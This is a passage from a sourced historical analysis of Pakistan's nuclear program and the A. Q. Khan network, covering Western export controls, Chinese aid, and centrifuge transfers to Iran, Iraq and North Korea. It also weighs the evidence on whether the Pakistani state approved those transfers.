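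### The campaign to stop the purchases

American intelligence was slow to notice Pakistan's centrifuge program because it was looking for plutonium. Analysts had made a similar mistake about China, expecting a plutonium bomb before China tested a uranium one in 1964. *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019) reports that the United States had worked with the Dutch, British and West Germans since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret. In a 1974 estimate, intelligence analysts judged it "highly unlikely" that a country could secretly start a centrifuge program without giving some sign of it, but they did not consider that the sign might come too late.

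The CIA completed a study of Pakistan's nuclear program on 26 April 1978 and concluded that even a very crude device was "probably many years away". The study covered only plutonium. If Laufer's date is correct, Pakistan had enriched uranium for the first time three weeks earlier.

British officials found the inverter purchases first. In the summer of 1978, a member of Parliament asked why a British subsidiary of Emerson was selling Pakistan the same type of inverter that Britain used for enrichment. Khan believed a German supplier had tipped off a Labour politician after losing an order. The British government stopped the shipments that autumn, but at least one had already gone through, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters.

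In November 1978 Britain and the United States began sending demarches, or formal diplomatic requests, to other supplier governments. Britain asked them to control inverter exports. The first American demarche went to 12 governments and focused on stopping Pakistan from finishing the French reprocessing plant, which France had abandoned that summer. The National Security Archive (2011) published the replies. Most governments agreed the problem was serious. Canadian and Japanese officials were surprised, and Swedish officials worried about how to control goods not on the list.

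American officials had competing aims. They wanted to restore the aid they had suspended over the reprocessing plant, and told Pakistan on 2 October 1978 that they could do so. By then they knew that Pakistan was "shopping around" for centrifuge technology, but in briefing notes for Congress they called the technical problems "enormous". Three months later, intelligence officers reported that Pakistan might already have the main components it had been missing and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work.

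By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 demarches. Williamson (1981) reviewed the results in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which took part in the campaign. He explained that the campaign aimed to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers and managers by forcing it to make what it could not buy abroad. The demarches had stopped shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland, including centrifuge rotors from a Swiss supplier. French authorities blocked an order for bellows, a centrifuge part that is hard to make, but only after 1,000 had gone through.

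The agency claimed that tighter controls had caused a "two-year delay" in enrichment, according to a National Security Archive summary reproduced in Malik (2011), *US & British Tried to Delay the Pakistani Nuclear Programme*. But the agency was judging its own work, and the claim is hard to test. In early 1979, American analysts expected Pakistan to have enough uranium for a test by 1983, or more likely 1984. If Albright's date of 1983 is right, Pakistan reached that point on time or slightly early, despite the controls and an earthquake. The forecast therefore doesn't support the two-year figure, though it may already have allowed for some delay.

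Khan's letters are better evidence that the campaign did some harm, because they are private complaints made at the time. In the spring of 1979 he wrote, in a simple code, "From everywhere our food is being stopped." That August he could not complete a deal in Canada. The letters don't show how much time he lost. Robert Gallucci, a State Department expert, had told the Dutch in February that Pakistan's ability to innovate when foreign supplies stopped was "questionable". His doubt was reasonable, but KRL's engineers overcame enough of the interruptions to finish the plant.

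### How the war in Afghanistan changed American priorities

The United States used aid as well as export controls to put pressure on Pakistan. On 6 April 1979 it announced that it had cut off economic and military aid. The Symington amendment, a US law, required the cutoff for countries that imported enrichment technology without proper safeguards. Officials had considered asking Congress to change the law because they also valued Pakistan as a moderate state in an unstable region.

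There was little sign that the pressure was working. Hummel thought Pakistan might give up the program only in return for security guarantees against India, and that supplier controls would only "buy time". India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, rejected a joint agreement not to develop nuclear weapons and said he would act at once "to smash it" if Pakistan was ready to test a bomb. By September, an official at the arms control agency admitted that he and most of his colleagues were stumped. Two months later, Gerard Smith, President Carter's envoy on proliferation, found little enthusiasm in Europe for a tougher line.

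The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the United States' route for sending aid to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered Zia $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". American diplomats kept trying to block sensitive exports, but they put less direct pressure on Pakistan over its nuclear program. In April 1980 the CIA reported that officials in Islamabad thought the United States had become "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability".

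They were largely right. In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress gave Pakistan a five-year waiver of the Symington amendment, according to the National Security Archive, though aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. In practice, this meant Pakistan could enrich uranium without losing its aid. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that the administration hoped a closer relationship would discourage a test.

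American officials still confronted Zia in private. In June 1982 Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters told him that the United States had "incontrovertible" proof that Pakistan was seeking nuclear weapons. Zia said he knew nothing about it but would ask his subordinates. According to Dawn, Walters reported that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

Smuggling cases had few consequences for Pakistan. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes the July 1984 arrest in Houston of Nazir Ahmed Vaid, who had tried to smuggle out switches that can trigger nuclear weapons. After a plea bargain, a court merely had him deported. Another case, the Pervez affair, became public in 1987 as the aid waiver was expiring, but the White House found a way to justify continuing the aid.

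The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of sustained sanctions, but it came too late to explain why the first effort failed. By December 1979 KRL had its designs and many of its parts, and Zia had already accepted the loss of American aid. Longer sanctions might have made the program more expensive, but nothing in the 1979 records suggests they would have persuaded him to stop.

### Who built the bomb

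The Commission designed the weapons that would use KRL's uranium, and had begun work on a uranium bomb in 1975. It also set out to produce uranium hexafluoride, and Butt, its buyer in Brussels, was at least as important to procurement as Khan, according to Arms Control Today's review of *Eating Grass*. In the two years after 1983, Pakistan carried out "cold tests" of a device to check the components without setting off a nuclear explosion.

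China helped Pakistan with both the uranium and the bomb. Khan said he met Chinese nuclear officials in September 1976, when he accompanied Pakistan's delegation to Mao Zedong's funeral. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) reports that he briefed them on the stolen enrichment technology and that Pakistan later helped build a plant at Hanzhong. In return, China supplied uranium hexafluoride. So the stolen European designs were spreading to another country years before Khan sold any for profit.

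Khan is an unreliable witness, but *Eating Grass* confirms that China gave Pakistan uranium hexafluoride, highly enriched uranium and the design of a bomb it had tested in 1966. Kahuta may therefore not have been Pakistan's only source of bomb material in the early 1980s. According to Laufer, Khan acquired the bomb's blueprints in the same years. Samar Mubarakmand, a leading Commission scientist, said that the Chinese gave only "limited technical help" and only when asked, but he had reason to play down foreign help to his own organization. American officials missed this too, telling the Dutch in February 1979 that China had no interest in helping Pakistan get the bomb.

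The two organizations competed throughout the program, and in *The Battle of the Khans* Krepon (2012) writes that Zia played their leaders against each other. The rivalry peaked in May 1998, when India tested nuclear weapons and Pakistan decided to test its own. Mubarakmand promised the prime minister that the Commission could be ready in 10 days. A KRL official then asked the Commission for two bombs that KRL could test, and Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister calling the Commission's scientists "carpenters and blacksmiths". The army chief gave the job to the Commission and, after Khan protested, let him and a few colleagues take part. Khan wanted to push the button, but the organizers chose a junior Commission scientist who had done the most to design the trigger mechanism.

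Pakistan gave A. Q. Khan its highest civilian honor twice, in 1996 and 1999, while Munir Khan received it only in 2012, 13 years after his death. Recent books have tried to correct the balance, but their writers have their own loyalties. Feroz Khan wrote a semiofficial history without interviewing A. Q. Khan. Fair (2023), reviewing Mansoor Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*, notes that Ahmed is Munir Khan's nephew and found many of his interview subjects through that connection. Even so, it is fairly clear who did what. A. Q. Khan brought the centrifuge designs and built the enrichment plant, while the Commission started the centrifuge project and turned the uranium into weapons.

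## 1987 to 1995: the sale to Iran and the offer to Iraq

In the mid-1980s KRL began to replace its P-1 centrifuges with P-2s, which each do more than twice as much separative work. This left Khan with P-1 parts that Pakistan no longer needed but a country without centrifuges might buy. Khan may have created some of the surplus deliberately. Laufer writes that he reportedly ordered twice as many components as Pakistan's program required.

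### How the buyers became sellers

Khan could sell the parts through the network he already used for imports. Tertrais (2007), in *Not a 'Wal-Mart', but an 'Imports-Exports Enterprise'*, argues that the network's exports make sense only alongside its earlier imports. The career of Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, one of Khan's main partners, supports this. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, took over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air conditioners to KRL. Through this work he got to know Khan and the European middlemen who supplied the laboratory with centrifuge parts.

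Tahir later told Malaysian police that the network was loose, with no fixed hierarchy, and that only some suppliers knew what the parts were for, according to a summary published by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Traders who had hidden that European goods were going to Pakistan could also hide that Pakistani goods were going to Iran.

The controls that Western governments had tightened since 1978 did little to stop this trade because they were meant to keep goods out of Pakistan. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services missed the shift completely because they believed Khan was working only for his own country. But according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, the services had begun to suspect Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s, and governments did little about it.

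Money was probably the main motive. A dossier quoted by the Independent Institute calls Khan's exports "much more lucrative" than his imports, and the sales also brought his suppliers more business. Albright and Hinderstein add that Khan resented Western controls and felt solidarity with other Muslim countries. From 1987 he and his colleagues published papers with technical details about centrifuges that Western countries kept secret. The papers may also have served as advertising, since any foreign government could read them and see that KRL understood its machines.

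### What Iran bought in 1987

Iran turned to the black market after failing to get nuclear technology elsewhere. Foreign companies had left nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion unfulfilled after the 1979 revolution, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007). In the mid-1980s Iran tried and failed to finish its power reactor at Bushehr and to buy research reactors from four countries. On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology, and said the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister approved five days later.

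Iran's contacts with the network had started earlier. Tahir said a German engineer, Heinz Mebus, took part in talks with Iran about centrifuge designs in about 1984 or 1985. Khan's own part is less clear. According to Henderson, Pervez Musharraf, who later became Pakistan's president, said a trip Khan made to Iran was about short-range missiles. Former Iranian diplomats said Khan made several trips from 1987 and received a villa on the Caspian coast for his help.

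In January 2005 Iran showed the IAEA a handwritten page that it called the only surviving record of the 1987 offer. The page had no date, names or signature, the agency's head of safeguards told its board in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). Iran did not hand over a copy until October 2007. The IAEA then judged from features of the page that it dated from 1987, but could not identify the writer.

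The IAEA's September 2005 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, lists what the network offered Iran. That report and the IAEA's follow-up in November also give Iran's account of what it accepted.

| Offered in 1987 | What Iran said it did |
|---|---|
| A sample centrifuge, taken apart, with drawings | Received drawings and some parts of one or two machines |
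| Materials for 2,000 centrifuges | Did not receive them from the network |
| Vacuum, electrical and workshop equipment | Bought a number of items directly from other suppliers |
| Equipment for turning enriched uranium into metal and casting it | Neither asked for it nor received it |

At about 2 SWU a year each, 2,000 P-1s could enrich almost enough uranium for one weapon a year. Laufer reports a much bigger deal, for 50,000 P-1s, but cites no source.

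Iran seems to have bought the information and then shopped for much of the equipment itself. It showed inspectors delivery documents for most of the items it said it had bought directly, and the IAEA wrote in its February 2006 report that these tended to confirm Iran's account. Once a buyer has the drawings and knows which companies make the parts, it can often avoid paying the middleman.

Iran also received more than the original Dutch design. Many of its documents dated from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, after Khan had left the Netherlands, and they included layouts for cascades and for a small plant. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that when inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognized a Dutch machine modified in distinctive ways. So the network was passing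 on some of what KRL had learned at Kahuta, at least the part that engineers could put on paper.

One of the documents, 15 pages long, described how to make uranium metal and cast it into hemispheres, which the IAEA linked to the production of nuclear weapon components. It gave no dimensions for such components. Iran said the network had included the document on its own initiative, and the IAEA found no sign that anyone had used it. In early 2006 Iran could not say when the document had arrived, but in 2007 it said the document had come with the P-1 papers in 1987. *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004) pointed out that a 2004 press report that the network had sold Iran "weapons components" was a misreading of a CIA reference to centrifuge parts.

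### The second sale

Iran says it had no contact with the network between 1987 and 1993. Then, by its account, the network offered centrifuge technology to an employee of a company that bought computers for Iran's state planning organization. The planning organization passed the offer to the Atomic Energy Organization, which accepted it. The IAEA could not confirm that the network had initiated the contact, and key members of the network gave different accounts of how the deal began.

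Iran bought parts for 500 P-1s and received a second set of P-1 drawings. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that even if all the machines had worked, they could have produced only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. Iran initially said its officials first met the middlemen in October 1994, but its own shipping papers showed that deliveries had begun that January. Iran then checked an official's passport and reported two trips in August and December 1993, dates that the passport's stamps supported.

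Tahir told police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir sent them on from Dubai on an Iranian company's ship. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and was kept in the apartment Khan used on his visits to Dubai. Laufer writes that this money was for P-2 parts, but the police summary mentions only used centrifuge units, which Albright and Hinderstein take to be P-1s.

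Pakistan's version contradicts both accounts. Its government said P-1 parts went to Iran from 1989 to 1991 and none were sent afterward, but Iran denies any contact in those years. The shipping papers and Tahir's testimony are good evidence that Pakistan is wrong about 1994 and 1995. They do not rule out earlier shipments, and in 2005 the IAEA was still asking why the network had supplied similar P-1 drawings twice. By 2007 it found Iran's account of the years from 1987 to 1993 "not inconsistent" with its own findings, which is weaker than a confirmation.

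The origin of the parts is uncertain too. The IAEA concluded that Libya had ordered most of them, although Tahir said Libya first approached Khan in 1997. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and their tests tended to support Iran's explanation that most of the particles had arrived on imported parts. That would fit Tahir's description of the machines as used, since Pakistan had produced highly enriched uranium.

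Many of the parts were of poor quality, and Iran complained. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network compensated Iran with a full set of general drawings for the P-2, a better machine whose design it only had to copy. Key members of the network confirmed this. The IAEA also investigated a report that Iran had received P-2 parts, but could not substantiate it.

Khan later told a different story. Gulf News' *Top scientist details Iran nuclear tradeoff* describes papers, obtained by The Washington Post, in which he wrote that Iran tried to buy finished atomic bombs from Pakistan at the end of the 1980s. He wrote that Pakistan instead gave Iran drawings, centrifuge parts and a list of suppliers. *Khan's story* quotes him valuing the deal Iran offered at "almost $10 billion".

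Albright and Brannan call Khan's claims unbelievable in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*. Iran says it received its first drawings in 1987, before the request for the bombs they supposedly replaced, which counts against his account. Arms Control Wonk (2010) points out that Khan also had an interest in presenting his exports as service to his country. According to a 2010 Carnegie Endowment summary, Albright thinks Pakistan's government did not approve most of the transfers to Iran.

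### Why Iran took so long

Pakistan had working centrifuges a little over two years after Khan came home. Iran had drawings of the same basic machine in 1987 but did not test one successfully until the end of the 1990s. It completed a cascade of 164 machines only in March 2006, according to IAEA report excerpts published in Dawn.

Most of the evidence about the delay comes from Iran, which had reasons to make its program look small. But the IAEA compared Iran's statements with purchasing records and interviews with members of the network, and found that they mostly matched.

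Iran seems to have made little effort in the first six years. It said that only three researchers worked on the project between 1987 and 1993, with little money, and that they never asked the network for technical help. Iran was at war with Iraq until August 1988, so funds and engineers were presumably scarce at first. Poor-quality parts cannot explain much of the slow progress in these years, because the 500 sets had not yet arrived.

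The bad parts held Iran back after 1994. Its officials met the middlemen up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to discuss the parts and ask how to fix problems in running the centrifuges. But Iran also had trouble making its own parts and building reliable centrifuges from them, so better imports would have solved only some of its problems. Equipment was not the main shortage. Iran bought machine tools in Europe, and its suppliers probably trained Iranians to use them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. A lack of tacit knowledge better explains the engineers' questions to the network and the mistake of assembling rotors with bare hands.

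Iran kept the project's staff small until 1997. Around 1998 it started additional studies at a university in Tehran, and within about a year it was testing centrifuges with uranium gas, without reporting the tests to the IAEA. The timing suggests that the shortage of people had mattered at least as much as the bad parts. But Iran's engineers also had ten years of practice by then, which may explain some of the progress.

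Iran says it did nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002. It first blamed a shortage of qualified staff and changes in management, and later said it had lacked the ability to master the machine. The IAEA was skeptical in 2005, because the contractor whom Iran hired in 2002 had modified the design soon after he supposedly saw it for the first time. In 2007 the agency still had no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 parts before 2002. The contractor found most of his materials in Iran, but foreign suppliers canceled his orders for tens of thousands of magnets, which caused some of the P-2's delay.

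The last part of the wait was political. After its enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed in 2002 and 2003, Iran suspended enrichment work under diplomatic pressure. It resumed the work only two months before completing the cascade.

Albright and Hinderstein think the network's help allowed Iran to skip many difficult research steps, but drawings and sample parts were not enough by themselves. Iran began with papers and three researchers, while Pakistan had Khan, an insider who had worked on the machines, along with a large staff and hundreds of millions of dollars. Because Iran lacked all of these advantages, the comparison can't show how much Khan's presence contributed on its own. Iran may also have had more in-person help than it admitted, since Laufer reports suspicions that Iranian scientists trained in Pakistan in the late 1980s.

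### The offer to Iraq

In the autumn of 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a middleman offered it Khan's services. Iraq already had a nuclear weapons program, and according to exportcontrols.info, it had planned in 1988 to have its first bomb by the summer of 1991. At least two experts from the German firm MAN Technologie had already supplied it with secret URENCO centrifuge designs. Iraq most needed help designing the bomb, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010).

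The middleman was a Pakistani called Malik Zahid. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB* reports that he gave a written proposal to the head of a front company for the Mukhabarat, Iraq's intelligence service, and claimed to work for a firm owned by Khan's brother. The Mukhabarat then sent the nuclear program a memo dated 6 October 1990, translated in the Wilson Center's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group Regarding a Letter* (1990). According to the memo, Khan and the middleman wanted money, and in return Khan would provide bomb designs and obtain equipment and materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai.

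According to the sales pitch quoted in Rediff (2010), Pakistan had needed 10 years and $300 million, but Iraq could have an atomic bomb in about three years for about $150 million. In effect, the sellers claimed that Pakistan's experience would save Iraq seven years and half the cost. The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010) describes another Iraqi memo, which mentions an advance payment of $5 million for a weapon design.

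Iraqi officials feared a trap. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the nuclear program, wrote that they used to ignore such proposals because hostile parties still practiced "entrapment". Pakistan was an American ally, and a US-led coalition was preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Iraqis could not meet Khan himself under these conditions, so the memo suggested meeting a middleman in Greece.

Still, the Iraqi officials did not turn the offer down. They asked for a sample of the detailed design and its calculations to check whether the sellers really had them. One official proposed making the request appear to come from the Mukhabarat alone, which would have hidden the nuclear program's interest. The Day quotes a margin note that suggests the Mukhabarat had vouched for the offer, but in the Wilson Center's translation the officials are still asking for that assurance. Former leaders of the program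 later told inspectors that no sample ever came. The Gulf War began in January 1991, and Albright and Hinderstein think Iraq may have run out of time.

Iraq's caution points to a general difficulty in selling secrets. The middleman could not prove that he had a bomb design without showing some of it, and a buyer who had seen enough to be convinced might no longer want to pay. He also could not offer an enforceable contract. An intelligence agency running a sting would have made the same promises and asked for the same secrecy, so nothing he said could prove that the offer was real. As far as anyone knows, no agency was running a sting against Iraq, but the possibility delayed the deal, and Khan's side ran out of time to complete it.

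The network had an easier start with Iran because Iran could examine drawings and a few parts before deciding on a larger order. But Iran's experience also shows that buyers face risks besides stings. Iran received bad parts from genuine sellers and could complain only to them. They compensated Iran, presumably to keep it as a customer.

In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, UN inspectors found the Iraqi papers on his farm. They included a memo that named Khan, described a supply route through Dubai and offered a bomb design for sale. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, and Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* notes that the papers' authenticity remained an open question. The IAEA judged that Khan had the "technical possibility" of providing what the papers described, according to a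 former inspector's article on OpEdNews. It also knew of a middleman with an office in Dubai and a connection to Khan. When the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, three years after the IAEA obtained the memo, they had not resolved whether the papers were authentic.

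## 1992 to 2002: North Korea and the role of the Pakistani state

Khan dealt with Iran and Iraq mostly through middlemen, but he went to North Korea himself. KRL was developing a missile with North Korean help, so he had official reasons to be there. The missile trade gave him cover for nuclear deals and makes it hard to tell which of his dealings there were private.

### A missile for KRL

Pakistan and North Korea had traded conventional arms since the 1970s. Their missile engineers got to know each other in the mid-1980s, when both countries were helping Iran in its war with Iraq, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report. In 1992 Pakistani officials went to North Korea to see a prototype of the No Dong, a medium-range ballistic missile, and returned the next year for a test flight. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto, the daughter of Zulfikar Ali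 Bhutto, visited Pyongyang in December 1993. Many analysts believe she discussed missile sales there, though she denied it.

KRL's rival, Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, took part in a separate program that built solid-fueled missiles, apparently with Chinese help. KRL worked with North Korea on a liquid-fueled missile, the Ghauri, based on the No Dong. Pakistan first tested the Ghauri in April 1998. It had a range of 1,500 kilometers and could carry a nuclear warhead to major Indian cities. Around the time of the test, intelligence agencies counted about nine flights a month from North Korea to Pakistan.

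Laufer writes that Khan made at least 13 trips to North Korea before his public confession in 2004, and the Congressional Research Service also gives 13. In a 2011 statement quoted by The Quint, Khan mentioned only two trips and said he made one at the request of General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in October 1999. Khan had good reason to give a low number, and 13 visits would not be surprising for the head of a joint missile project.

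### What North Korea received

North Korea already had a plutonium program, but it had promised to freeze that program under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States. Centrifuges offered another route to a bomb, one that would be hard to detect by satellite.

Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, dates North Korea's first attempts to study centrifuges to about 1987. Khan reportedly told a top Pakistani general that North Korea had bought from him as early as the 1980s but had not managed to use the goods. If so, North Korea, like Iran, had trouble turning purchases into working machines. A larger deal took shape in the mid-1990s. A Pakistani official involved in the later investigation of Khan said North Korea ordered P-1 parts from 1997 to 2000.

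Musharraf's account of these transfers changed several times. In October 2002 he called the allegation "absolutely baseless" (Carnegie Endowment, 2002). In February 2004, two weeks after Khan's confession, he said investigators had found no evidence of transfers to any country except Iran and Libya. The Congressional Research Service dates his first admission to his September 2006 memoir, but VOA reports that he had told The New York Times a year earlier that Khan sent North Korea more than a dozen centrifuges. In the memoir he raised the number to "nearly two dozen", a mix of P-1s and P-2s, according to The Morung Express' *Musharraf conquered Washington, but not Pakistan*.

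Musharraf also said that these transfers alone could not give North Korea a bomb, which is consistent with the centrifuges' low output. Two dozen P-1s, at about 2 SWU a year each, would need about a century to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and two dozen P-2s would need about 40 years. But North Korea could take sample machines apart and copy them, especially if it also had the drawings.

A Japanese press report gave a far higher figure of 2,000 to 3,000 rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the machines. With that many working P-1s, North Korea could have fueled about one weapon a year. A shipment that large would have given it the core of an enrichment plant, while one of the size Musharraf described would have given it samples to copy.

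The smaller figure fits better with what North Korea did next. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea had begun a centrifuge program in 2000 and started seeking large quantities of materials for it in 2001. In April 2003 German authorities stopped a shipment of aluminum tubing that seemed intended for the outer casings of P-2s. A country trying to make its own machines from samples would seek these materials. A country that had bought rotors and still needed everything else might seek them too, so the evidence does not rule out the larger figure.

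Khan's own statements support the basic fact of a transfer. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary 2004) reports that after his arrest he signed a statement taking responsibility for sending North Korea "old and discarded" machines, drawings, technical data and depleted uranium hexafluoride. The statement is less reliable because he signed it in custody, but a letter he wrote to his wife in December 2003, before his arrest, also mentioned "some drawings and machines" for North Korea. Musharraf had previously denied the transfer but eventually agreed that it happened, although he and Khan blamed each other for nearly everything else. The transfer of sample machines is thus well supported, but the exact number is less certain because it comes from Musharraf alone.

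Khan also wrote in the letter that a top general had accepted a $3 million bribe from North Korea through him and then told him to send the drawings and machines. Nobody has confirmed this, and Khan had an obvious motive to implicate the army, because he wrote the letter for his wife to use against the government if it turned on him.

North Korea has denied receiving any of this. In January 2004 its vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, told an unofficial American delegation that the country had no program to make highly enriched uranium. This is the weakest of the three accounts. Both Pakistani accounts contradict it, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors what looked like a working centrifuge plant, with machines that resembled the P-2.

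### Did Pakistan pay for missiles with centrifuges?

Many analysts suspect a barter. By 1996 Pakistan's foreign currency reserves had fallen to $773 million, enough for about three weeks of imports, and it owed North Korea for missiles. Musharraf denied any exchange and said that "whatever we bought from North Korea is with money". He had reason to deny it, because a barter would have implicated the government and could have led to American sanctions.

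Clary gives two reasons to doubt that the state needed such a deal. Pakistan had better, solid-fueled missile technology from China by 1997, when the exchange supposedly took place. It also had a defense budget of nearly $3 billion, so it could presumably have found another way to pay.

These are good objections to barter as a national strategy, but they apply less well to KRL. The Chinese technology had gone to the rival program, and Khan needed North Korea to continue his own missile program. He also had surplus old P-1s that he could give away with almost no loss. A barter would have made sense for Khan even if Pakistan as a whole had little need for one.

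According to Pollack, Khan later admitted that he sent centrifuges and other equipment as partial payment for the missiles. In a 2008 interview carried by Fox News (2015), Khan said that Pakistan's government tried to return missiles after the 1999 Kargil conflict with India to avoid paying for them, but that he persuaded it to keep them and pay. North Korea most likely received both money and centrifuges, so proof that Pakistan paid cash would not be enough to clear it of trading centrifuges for missiles.

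### The case that the state approved

Pakistan's official position is that Khan acted for himself, without the knowledge of his civilian or military superiors. Musharraf described him to CBS News as a lone wolf who had leaked the secrets for "ego, satisfaction and money". The government has also argued that nuclear exports are hard to spot. Musharraf told CNN that nuclear technology is "in computers, on paper and in the minds of people".

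That argument works for drawings, but Khan also shipped hardware. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, notes that large quantities of sensitive equipment entered and left Pakistan over many years. KRL could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect its imports or exports. Khan traveled to North Korea with military staff from KRL. Pakistan's export rules also exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defense.

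This evidence shows that the state provided planes, escorts and exemptions, but not that officials knew what was in every crate. KRL also had a legitimate missile trade, which would explain the same arrangements. A customs officer who saw a KRL shipment leave for Pyongyang would have had no particular reason to suspect that it contained centrifuges.

In June 2000 Pakistan's government published a notice on how companies could export nuclear goods, including gas centrifuges. Such advertisements are sometimes taken as proof that Pakistan openly sold nuclear equipment, but this one looks more like a clumsy attempt at regulation. Exporters would have needed a certificate from the Atomic Energy Commission, which would have given Khan's rivals a say over his sales. The US State Department thought the list of goods had simply come from international control lists, and the Ministry of Commerce withdrew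 the notice within days.

KRL's brochures are harder to explain. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, the laboratory handed out a catalog of "nuclear-related products", and its staff told a reporter from the defense publisher Jane's that the government had approved everything for export. Pakistani intelligence later said the brochures were not authentic. Breivik and Toft find this denial unconvincing because they read the earlier notice as an official offer to export. Even without that argument, it is hard to see how KRL could have promoted nuclear goods at an arms fair in Pakistan without any official noticing. The staff's claim of approval is weaker evidence because a seller would say the same whether or not it was true.

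Khan has accused several generals of knowing about the transfers. According to one account, he named three successive army chiefs, Abdul Waheed, Jehangir Karamat and Musharraf. Several reports say Karamat secretly visited Pyongyang in December 1997, but he denies going there or knowing of any nuclear deal. In the 2008 interview, Khan said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, when Musharraf ruled Pakistan.

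But Pollack notes that Khan has said at different times that he acted alone, that the military ordered the sales and that foreigners did it all. According to Dawn, Musharraf wrote in his memoir that Pakistani intelligence had intercepted a letter in which Khan advised contacts in Iran to name dead people to investigators, as he was doing in Pakistan. Musharraf had his own reasons to discredit Khan, however.

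The best evidence that Pakistan's leadership knew something comes from Musharraf. He wrote that in 1999 he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts had come to KRL disguised as missile engineers and were getting "secret briefings". If North Korea kept ordering parts until 2000, as the Pakistani investigator said, the trade continued after Pakistan's most powerful officer had reason to suspect it. He may have failed to stop it without having approved it.

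The evidence of military support is stronger for Iran. General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted an alliance with Iran against American influence. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States did not support it adequately. Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador, said that in 1991 Beg described an understanding to trade nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons. Beg calls Rowen's story a lie, but he later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges and assured him they were outdated.

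Clary points out that Beg can't account for everything, since the sales to Iran started in 1987, when General Zia was still in power, and continued for years after Beg retired. The analyst Simon Henderson sees a consistent state policy, in which Pakistan first bartered centrifuge technology with China and North Korea and later used exports to Muslim countries to put pressure on the United States. In *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (2006), the Indian analyst Rajesh Kumar Mishra makes the more limited charge that Pakistan hid the extent of its agencies' complicity by declaring the case closed.

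### The case that Khan had too much freedom

Some writers take a position between these two and think the government gave Khan so much freedom that he could mix state business with his own. Christopher Clary moved towards this view as he studied the case. In a 2004 article he called the evidence indeterminate. In *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, his thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Clary (2005) concluded that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight".

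His explanation starts with how Pakistan organized its program. The government wanted a bomb quickly and in secret, so it let Khan spend and import as he liked and asked few questions. Four agencies screened new staff in the nuclear program, but top officials needed clearance only from their own organizations, so Khan in effect vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The army assigned officers to oversee security at KRL, but it chose men close to retirement, who had reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer.

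Clary also argues in his thesis, as quoted by Dawn, that the dangers to Pakistan were "too great, the benefits too small", and that the clearest beneficiaries were Khan and his associates. This is persuasive for Libya, which paid KRL an estimated $50 million to $100 million, but less so for countries that could offer Pakistan something besides money. North Korea had a missile that KRL wanted, and Beg hoped for an ally in Iran. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that states give nuclear help mainly to serve their strategic interests, since it is rarely very profitable. On his theory, a low price is only weak evidence against state approval.

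Gordon Corera, a BBC correspondent who wrote a book about the network, treats each deal separately. In a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), he said Khan was on the whole a lone actor, but that Pakistani officials had "a pretty good idea" about the North Korean barter. He described the Libyan sale as much closer to private business.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research group, also examined the question in its dossier *Nuclear Black Markets*. A passage that appears to come from the dossier, reposted as *end of aq network* (2009), rejects the official story that one errant man duped his associates, and describes Khan's relationship with the government as hard to define. Breivik and Toft go somewhat further and think that powerful people in the army or the government must have given at least tacit consent.

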